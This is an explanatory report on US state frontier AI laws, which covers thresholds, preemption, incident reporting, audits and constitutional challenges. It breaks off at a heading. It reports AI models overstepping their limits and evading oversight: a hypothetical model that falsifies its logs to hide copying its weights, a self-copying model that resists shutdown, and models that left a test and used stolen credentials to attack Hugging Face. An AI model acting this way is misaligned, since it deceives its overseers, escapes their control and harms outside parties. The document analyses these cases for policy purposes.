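# State AI laws as national policy, and who is competent to judge frontier AI risks

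## What are frontier AI laws, and who in the United States can make them?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and aim to prevent mass casualties or very large damage. Three states have enacted them: California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. The laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. Because the same few companies offer the same models in every state, the three states' laws now shape what developers do nationwide, and people disagree about whether those states' legislatures should make these decisions.

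### Which models and which companies

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. That description is too vague for a legal test, so legislators use the amount of computation in a model's training instead. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, first defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months. The count includes any later training the developer does on an existing model, so a company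 cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

Legislators like this measure because a company can calculate it before training a model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Under the review criteria, the test for coverage should be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. A model's danger, by contrast, can be assessed only by testing, and testers disagree about the results.

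*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The European Union sets the threshold for its heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets its AI Office add smaller models by name. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The list is probably too short, because developers seldom publish how much computation a model took and Epoch AI has to estimate it from what they do disclose.

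These laws separately use revenue to identify the companies that can afford the paperwork. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, but the heaviest duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Frontier developers with less revenue must still report serious incidents and publish a transparency report, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as less stringent. In the act's findings, the legislature explained that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

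In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or worse. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The legislature acknowledged in that act's findings that smaller developers may come to pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. New York's legislators tried to address the problem directly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. They wrote a lower cost threshold for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one. They later removed it, and CSIS suspects they saw that some other technique could produce small, powerful models just as well.

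### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things the statute lists.

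The act's definition covers, among other things, a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. For example, a model might coach a person with no laboratory training through making a nerve agent and correct their mistakes. A model that only repeats information already public in much the same form falls outside the definition.

The cyberattack clause covers a model that attacks with no meaningful human oversight, for instance one that breaks into a utility's network on its own and shuts down a regional power grid. According to CSIS, Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April 2026, can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Finding a vulnerability is a necessary first step in an attack, but it is far from causing a billion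 dollars in damage. A hacker who directs a model at every step seems to fall outside the clause, since a human is then supervising. The clause also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

The third kind of risk is loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. An example would be a model that copied itself to outside servers and kept running after engineers tried to shut it down. This would count as catastrophic under the law only if it could lead to deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale.

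Illinois and New York use nearly the same wording as California. The Illinois bill has the same casualty and damage figures, and New York lowered its casualty figure from 100 people to 50 to match, according to CSIS. None of these definitions covers discrimination, deepfakes or lost jobs, however many people they hurt. The European rules are broader and also cover violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

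### Who may legislate

The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the states a general power to govern for the sake of public health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the "police power". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, quote the Supreme Court's description of it as a power that the states possess and the federal government does not. California therefore did not need federal authorization to legislate on the dangers of AI, just as it does not need it to write a building code.

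Congress can make laws only under the powers the Constitution gives it. One of these, in Article I, is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which is broad enough to cover AI. A company in San Francisco that sells customers in Ohio access to a model is plainly engaged in such commerce, so Congress could regulate frontier developers if it had the votes.

The federal government and the states can regulate the same company at the same time. If their rules conflict, federal law prevails because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". This displacement of state law is called preemption.

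Congress sometimes explicitly bars states from legislating on a subject, which is called express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Courts may also infer preemption when a statute does not state it. They find field preemption where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law, as with nuclear safety. They find conflict preemption where a company cannot obey both federal and state law, as would happen if federal law fixed the exact wording of a drug label and a state required different wording. Courts can also strike down a state law because it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply with both laws.

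In all of these cases, courts look for what Congress intended, which the Supreme Court has called the "ultimate touchstone". The Court has at times also presumed that federal law does not override the states' police powers unless Congress clearly meant it to, but Adkins and colleagues show that it applies this presumption inconsistently. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI statute whose purpose a court could examine. This is one reason both sides care so much about the wording of any future act, in which Congress can decide how much room to leave the states.

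Congress has two broad options, a federal floor or a federal ceiling. A floor is a minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A ceiling bars states from requiring more than federal law does. The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in the House of Representatives, has gone from a ceiling to a floor within five months. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a clause in the bill that would set a ceiling by barring states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that turns the clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive.

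### From a veto to three statutes

The state laws arrived within two years, and each drew on the ones before it.

- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, exposed them to liability for harm, and obliged them to be able to turn off models under their direct control.
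- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter bill from the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. The shutdown requirement is gone.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that she did so a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul had first won a promise from legislators to rewrite the act with California's law as the base, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports.
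- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315. It builds on the California and New York laws, Dougherty (2026) reports, and it is the first to require independent audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the audit duty a year later.

CSIS sees this history as a sorting process in which the most burdensome bills failed and those closest to what companies already did became law. That account fits SB 1047 well, but it fits Illinois's audit requirement less well, since California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passage and New York dropped one too.

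Congress has passed no comparable law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts among the industry's setbacks. Since then the main attempts to override the states have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill under revision on December 1, 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, who also report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but neither the state legislator nor the privacy advocate on a Washington panel on December 1 expected a comprehensive federal law within twelve months, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists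 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The industry representative on the panel expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be.

### Two disputes

There are two separate questions about who should make frontier AI policy. One is whether California, New York and Illinois or the federal government should write the rules for frontier developers. The other is whether elected politicians or national security specialists, some of whom hold clearances to see classified evidence, should judge how likely an AI catastrophe is and what to do about it.

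People often confuse the case for expert judgment with the case for federal law, because the specialists in question work for the federal government. This confusion predates the AI debate. Adkins and colleagues report that supporters of preemption commonly cite both uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. They quote the lawyer Alan Untereiner, who in 2010 credited preemption with leaving complex rules to "expert regulators with a broad national perspective" rather than to municipal officials, elected state judges and juries. But an official can easily have a national perspective without expertise, or the reverse, because the first comes from working at the national level and the second from training and experience.

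Congress is also a legislature, and it could limit how strict state laws can be without consulting any security specialists. A state can rely on federal judgment while keeping its own statute. For example, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

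The speakers at the December panel also did not divide into clear sides. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to lead and to match the strongest state protections, but he questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise to oversee AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, defended state lawmaking on deepfakes, fraud and children's safety but would have the federal government address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His own Utah bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, is in some tension with that position. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for one national standard on the ground that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. That argument does not depend on whether the federal government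 has security expertise.

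## How can one state's law govern AI developers across the country?

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer trains it once and offers the same model in every state. If California sets conditions on how the developer manages the model's risks, people in Ohio also use a model that meets those conditions.

SB 53's main duties apply to the company as a whole and do not depend on individual sales. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a reprint of the enacted text, a large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and publish it on its website, where people in any state can read it. The developer must also follow its framework. If it fails to do so, or makes a materially false statement about following it, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and nothing in the text limits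 this to conduct inside California.

Leaving a state to avoid its AI law would cost a developer far more than complying. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". To avoid it, a company would have to close its New York offices, block New York users and drop every bank and hospital there that runs its model. If it stays, it has to write documents that the largest developers mostly write anyway. California's legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Leaving California would be even harder, since much of the industry's money is there. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that put the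 state's AI-related venture capital for the year at $366 billion, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel named this kind of spread the "California effect" in the 1990s, with car emissions as his best-known example. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for a waiver because it was regulating smog before Congress did. Since 1977 other states have been free to adopt California's standards as long as they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have. For years carmakers sold a cleaner car in California and a "49-state" version elsewhere. As more states copied California, carmakers had less reason to make the 49-state version.

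Privacy rules spread without a special federal arrangement. In 2003 California passed a law requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. A website's owner can't easily tell which visitors are Californian, and showing the policy to everyone costs nothing extra, so posted policies became normal nationwide. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gives residents the right to see and delete the data a company holds on them. Microsoft extended those rights to all its American customers, but other companies offered them only to Californians, since a company can sort deletion requests by home address.

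A state's rule can spread across the country only if the state's market is too large for companies to abandon. The rule must also be stricter than those companies face elsewhere, or they will have nothing to change, and making a separate version of their product for the state must be impossible or expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who studied the same process in European Union law, adds that the regulator must be able to enforce its rules.

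AI easily meets the condition about market size, since roughly one in five Americans lives in California, New York or Illinois. It only partly meets the condition about separate versions. A company cannot split a training run or a public document by state, but it usually knows roughly where its users are and could delay a release or switch off a feature in one state. The three frontier AI laws mostly regulate training, risk management and publication, which helps explain why their effects extend nationwide. A law on what a chatbot may tell a state's residents would be easier to follow in that state alone.

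The comparison with car rules is weakest on strictness. Companies follow the state AI laws nationwide partly because doing so changes little, which is poor evidence that they would do the same with a stricter law. States that adopt California's car rules must also copy them exactly, so a carmaker faces at most two standards, California's and the federal one. AI laws have no such requirement. New York and Illinois chose to match California's AI law, and a fourth state could write something quite different. California's influence over cars is not secure either. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of its waivers, which the state challenged in court.

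### What the three laws require

The frontier AI framework is the core of all three laws. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and its protection of unreleased model weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the state requires only that it publish and follow them. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully weaken its commitments as long as it explains why.

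All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers matters such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York and California have identical requirements for both documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, follows them closely but requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form.

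The main differences lie in deadlines, audits and penalties:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred | 72 hours from reasonably believing that one occurred |
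| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration by large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
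| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| State's first public summary of incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. New York's act does not, but it gives its regulator more discretion. The new office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication duties, so New York's requirements could diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature. California and Illinois both object to federal preemption, but they also preempt local regulation. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois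 allows only the state to regulate frontier models.

Illinois's audit is the largest addition. Each year a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may limit note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

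It isn't clear who will do the audits. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. The law firm Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the Illinois bill for similar reasons and urged the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that large accounting firms were already entering the field. The 2028 start date gives them some time. California passed separate laws on AI auditors in 2026.

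### One incident, three states

These laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Even if no one is injured, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

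Suppose a San Francisco developer took in more than $500 million last year and has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use the model for programming before its release. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, they discover that the model has falsified its activity logs to hide an attempt to copy its weights to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, and the model was not being tested for deception. The company's lawyers decide that morning that the event meets the definition.

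The company's deadlines are then as follows:

- Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m.: if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. All three laws use nearly the same words here, so one call might satisfy them all. A failed copying attempt probably would not trigger this duty.
- Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m.: reports are due at New York's new office and at both Illinois recipients.
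- Tuesday, March 16: the report is due at California's Office of Emergency Services.

These duties don't conflict. Each state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use, so the company can send the same one-page report to all four offices by Thursday. For any developer that all three states cover, California's 15-day deadline no longer matters much, and New York and Illinois have in effect set the national deadline.

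Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe the 72-hour rule as a marked departure from California's law. The difference matters most when the facts are unclear. If the engineers needed a week to work out whether the model had hidden its actions or a software fault had garbled the logs, California's reporting period might not have started, since it runs from discovery. In New York and Illinois a reasonable belief is enough, so the company might have to report on partial evidence. All three states let it file an amended report later.

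If the company changes its framework in response, California and New York require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company also sends all three states its next confidential summary of risks from internal use, which is normally due every three months. The public may learn very little, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymous, combined information. This event might appear in early 2028 as part of a total.

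If the company reported nothing, it would risk a first penalty of up to $1 million in each of the three states. The maximum total of $3 million is 0.6 percent of the minimum revenue for a large frontier developer.

A federal reporting rule could complicate this arrangement. New York, like California, may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports, although the state would still require copies at the same time. Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. A federal law without audits would therefore simplify reporting in New York and California but leave Illinois's duties in place. If a company chose the federal route in Illinois and then broke the federal rules, it would also break Illinois law. Akerman points out that the state's attorney general could then enforce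 federal duties that the federal government had chosen not to enforce.

### Matching laws or stronger ones

State officials intended their laws to have national influence. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Daily Herald reports that when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation. Didech was more reluctant, saying "the states shouldn't be doing this" in remarks that Akerman quotes, but he thought state laws would make a federal one more likely. His colleagues in the House passed the bill 110 to 0.

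OpenAI has turned this pattern into a strategy, which Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). Lehane would prefer a national law. Until there is one, he wants states to pass laws that mirror one another and so create a de facto national standard, which Congress could later adopt. Its core elements would be published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argues that further provisions create a patchwork that regulators struggle to enforce and that diverts developers' resources from safety. He also thinks federal experts, not states, should handle major national security decisions and highly technical reviews.

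Anthropic's approach is clearest from the bills it has supported. It endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it and then backed Illinois's bill, which added audits. Akerman reports that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said the Illinois law would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". A baseline still lets other states require more, and some legislators are already trying to do so. In May 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced another bill to add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

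Accounts of Anthropic's role in Illinois differ somewhat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says Anthropic backed a bill competing with SB 315. Akerman says Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315 throughout. Both accounts could be true, since a company can back two bills at once.

The companies' positions are also closer in practice than they sound. OpenAI supported the audits too. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then asked California to go beyond the shared template. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose its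 confidential information. If California agreed and the other states did not follow, their laws would match less closely. The companies seem to differ mainly over whether each new state should stop at the common elements or treat them as a starting point.

Critics think the companies are writing their own rules. Gizmodo argues that if OpenAI won in Illinois, it would have shaped the laws that govern it in three of the largest Democratic states. It also cites an estimate by the news site CalMatters that technology companies spent about $40 million on lobbying in California in 2025. Matching laws let the companies run one compliance program for the whole country. And once legislators have a template that developers accept, it becomes harder to pass anything as demanding as SB 1047, which included liability for harm. Lehane's warning against "policy creep" is in effect an argument against such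 additions.

Still, the charge that companies dictate the rules goes too far. Gizmodo writes that OpenAI only "ultimately" endorsed SB 53, and some in the industry opposed the audit requirement. Akerman reports that Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to Illinois legislators on the morning of the House vote asking them to reject the bill, and that its chief executive called the planned regime "all liability and no standards".

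### How far the standard reaches

The laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but the public sees little of this oversight. The developer's framework must address internal use, and the state receives regular summaries of the risks. But the developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and SB 53 does not count giving outsiders access mainly for testing. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally for months before it had to publish anything specific about that model.

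The attack on Hugging Face exposed a further gap. A model can break into another company's computers without clearly triggering a report. OpenAI had set the models to hack as part of a test, but it had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The models used stolen credentials, among other means. No reports suggest injuries or a billion dollars in damage, so the attack would have been a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also argue that the hacking test was designed to elicit such behavior. The amendment OpenAI proposed would address such conduct directly, which suggests that the company sees the gap too.

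State laws differ on whether they cover developers with no presence in the state. California's SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models in the state, so its wording would cover a company that trained a frontier model in Texas and used it only there, though the Constitution may not allow that. New York's act would not apply to the same company. Illinois's act is less clear. Latham & Watkins' lawyers treat the whole act as covering developers that build, deploy or operate a model in the state, but those words appear only in the section on registration. The wording of California's law might also cover a company in Beijing that posts its weights online, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

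**Penalties.** The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes of New York's law "modest", and California's maximum fine for repeat violations is even lower. A court might count several violations in one episode, which would raise the total, but a company might well accept a fine rather than delay an important release. All three penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. Smaller companies must also report incidents, but none of the acts sets a fine for failing to do so. Bad publicity, lawsuits under other laws and pressure from customers probably do more than the fines to make companies comply.

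New York and California both gave up stricter rules for AI developers. New York's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of serious harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It would also have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final law has no ban on release. California had already dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

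As a result, none of the three states can approve a frontier model before release or order a company to withdraw one under these acts. The closest provision requires a company to follow its own framework. If a company has promised not to release a model above a set level of risk and does so anyway, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. If it never made that promise, or replaced it with a weaker one and published its reasons, the state has nothing in the framework to enforce.

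### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only California's is in force in December 2026, and no penalty under it appears to have become public. The largest state action against a frontier developer relies on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (a legal demand for information) in September, and sued the company on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models.

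Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Los Angeles Times reports. He says the company knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its tests better and control its agents more tightly. The newspaper's report mentions no claim under SB 53. The act's narrow definition of an incident and its $1 million cap could explain why, and the act preserves companies' duties under other laws.

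A state can demand answers from an AI developer without a frontier AI statute. Pennsylvania is not one of the three states that have one, but it joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI about the same attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's SB 53 adds regular reporting, which should give officials information before they have a reason to sue. Outsiders cannot yet tell how well that works, because the Office of Emergency Services' first summary of the incidents it has reviewed is not due until January 1, 2027, according to the state's register of official reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

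## Does the Constitution let a state do this, and can the President stop it?

A state can probably make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the President cannot cancel such a law on his own authority. Nobody appears to have tested either point on SB 53 itself, and no lawsuit against the act was publicly known by December 2026. The main court rulings of 2026 concern other state AI laws: a Colorado act on biased decisions, a California act on training data and a Minnesota ban on fake nude images. Elon Musk's company xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, brought all three cases.

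### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution does not expressly ban state laws that affect trade among the states. Courts have inferred a limit from Congress's power over that trade, and they apply it even where Congress has left the power unused, or "dormant". The limit mainly guards against protectionism. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let local wineries ship directly to customers but kept wineries in other states from doing the same. A state can save a discriminatory law only by showing that it had no other way to achieve a legitimate purpose, and states rarely succeed.

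SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based, and much of its burden falls on California companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A challenger could make a slightly stronger argument against the New York and Illinois laws, which mainly burden out-of-state companies. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil refiners from running gas stations, and because the state had no refiners of its own, the ban affected only out-of-state refiners.

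Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts should uphold a law that treats everyone alike unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name, although the company already packed them 31 miles away in California. The Supreme Court struck down the order, which would have required the company to build a plant costing about $200,000.

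Until 2023, challengers often also argued that a state may not control business conduct beyond its borders. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) largely ended that argument. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of what they eat comes from other states, so the ban in effect set the size of pens in Iowa and North Carolina. The pork producers conceded that the ban did not discriminate against out-of-state producers, but argued that its effects outside California made it almost automatically void. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases were aimed at protectionism, and that a great many state laws affect conduct elsewhere.

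But the justices split over *Pike*. Five upheld the dismissal of the producers' case, but for different reasons. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan were willing to weigh them but thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. The other four would have let the case continue. So six justices still accepted the balancing test, and a court could apply it to SB 53.

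After *Ross*, a company cannot defeat SB 53 merely by showing that a framework it published for California also governs its engineers in Seattle. But in a footnote, the Court excluded from this rule laws that directly regulate transactions outside a state by people with no connection to it. SB 53's wording seems to cover a company that trained and used its model only in Texas, and the footnote would help that company. A court would probably exempt the company and leave the act in force for everyone else. The leading American developers could not use this argument because they all do business in California.

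Challengers would do better with *Pike*. A developer already has to satisfy three states' rules, and 47 more states could still legislate. A challenger could also argue that the benefit is doubtful, because California cannot stop a dangerous release under SB 53 and the catastrophes the act is meant to prevent have not happened. The Court has counted conflicting rules against a state law before. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), it struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and no truck could legally cross both states with the same equipment.

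California has the stronger argument, at least for now. A developer can meet all three states' duties with much the same documents, whereas truckers could not meet conflicting state rules with the same mudguards. The pork producers estimated that their production costs would rise by about 9 percent, and they still lost. If a company argued that SB 53 does little good because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, it would also be admitting that the act costs them little.

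The state can also cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the danger is real. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of AI agents attacking the company for about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Illinois's audit requirement would be harder to defend than SB 53, because it costs more and the supply of qualified auditors is uncertain. If a fourth state passed a law incompatible with the existing three, that law would be open to a much stronger challenge.

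### Foreign affairs and national security

The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down state laws that interfered with foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), it struck down a Massachusetts ban on state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. A few months after Massachusetts passed the ban, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the President tighten or lift them as Burma's conduct changed. The Court unanimously found that the state's fixed penalty undercut the President's bargaining power. The decision rested on that federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI that SB 53 could obstruct in the same way.

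*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more useful to SB 53's opponents, because the Supreme Court blocked a state law that, like most of SB 53, required disclosure. California had told insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find unpaid claims. The President had meanwhile agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a fund and an international commission. The Court held 5–4 that California's law interfered with that policy, even though the agreement did not expressly override state law.

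SB 53 is safer because it regulates companies' safety practices at home and singles out no foreign country, whereas the insurance law dealt with the same wartime claims that the President was negotiating over. SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. The Court has since read *Garamendi*, the insurance case, narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that the President could not, without Congress, make Texas reconsider a death sentence to carry out an international court's judgment. It described *Garamendi* as one of a narrow group of cases about settling claims with foreign governments.

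The Justice Department has used a broader version of the national-interest argument against Colorado. *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that the department's lawyers joined xAI in arguing that the state's law jeopardized the country's position as "the global AI leader". On its own, that argument would also justify voiding state rules for ports, chip factories and steel mills, which all matter in a contest with China. Courts do not void those rules for that reason.

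A more specific federal policy could change the result. If the President agreed with another government to keep certain test results secret, and SB 53 required a developer to publish them, the developer could invoke *Garamendi* against that duty. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has gone further than the Supreme Court. In 2012 it struck down a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide without finding a conflicting agreement. But it concluded that the state's real purpose was to take a position on foreign affairs, which would be hard to say about incident reports. Classified information is a simpler issue because federal law already restricts who may receive it and would prevail over a state reporting duty.

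### Compelled disclosure

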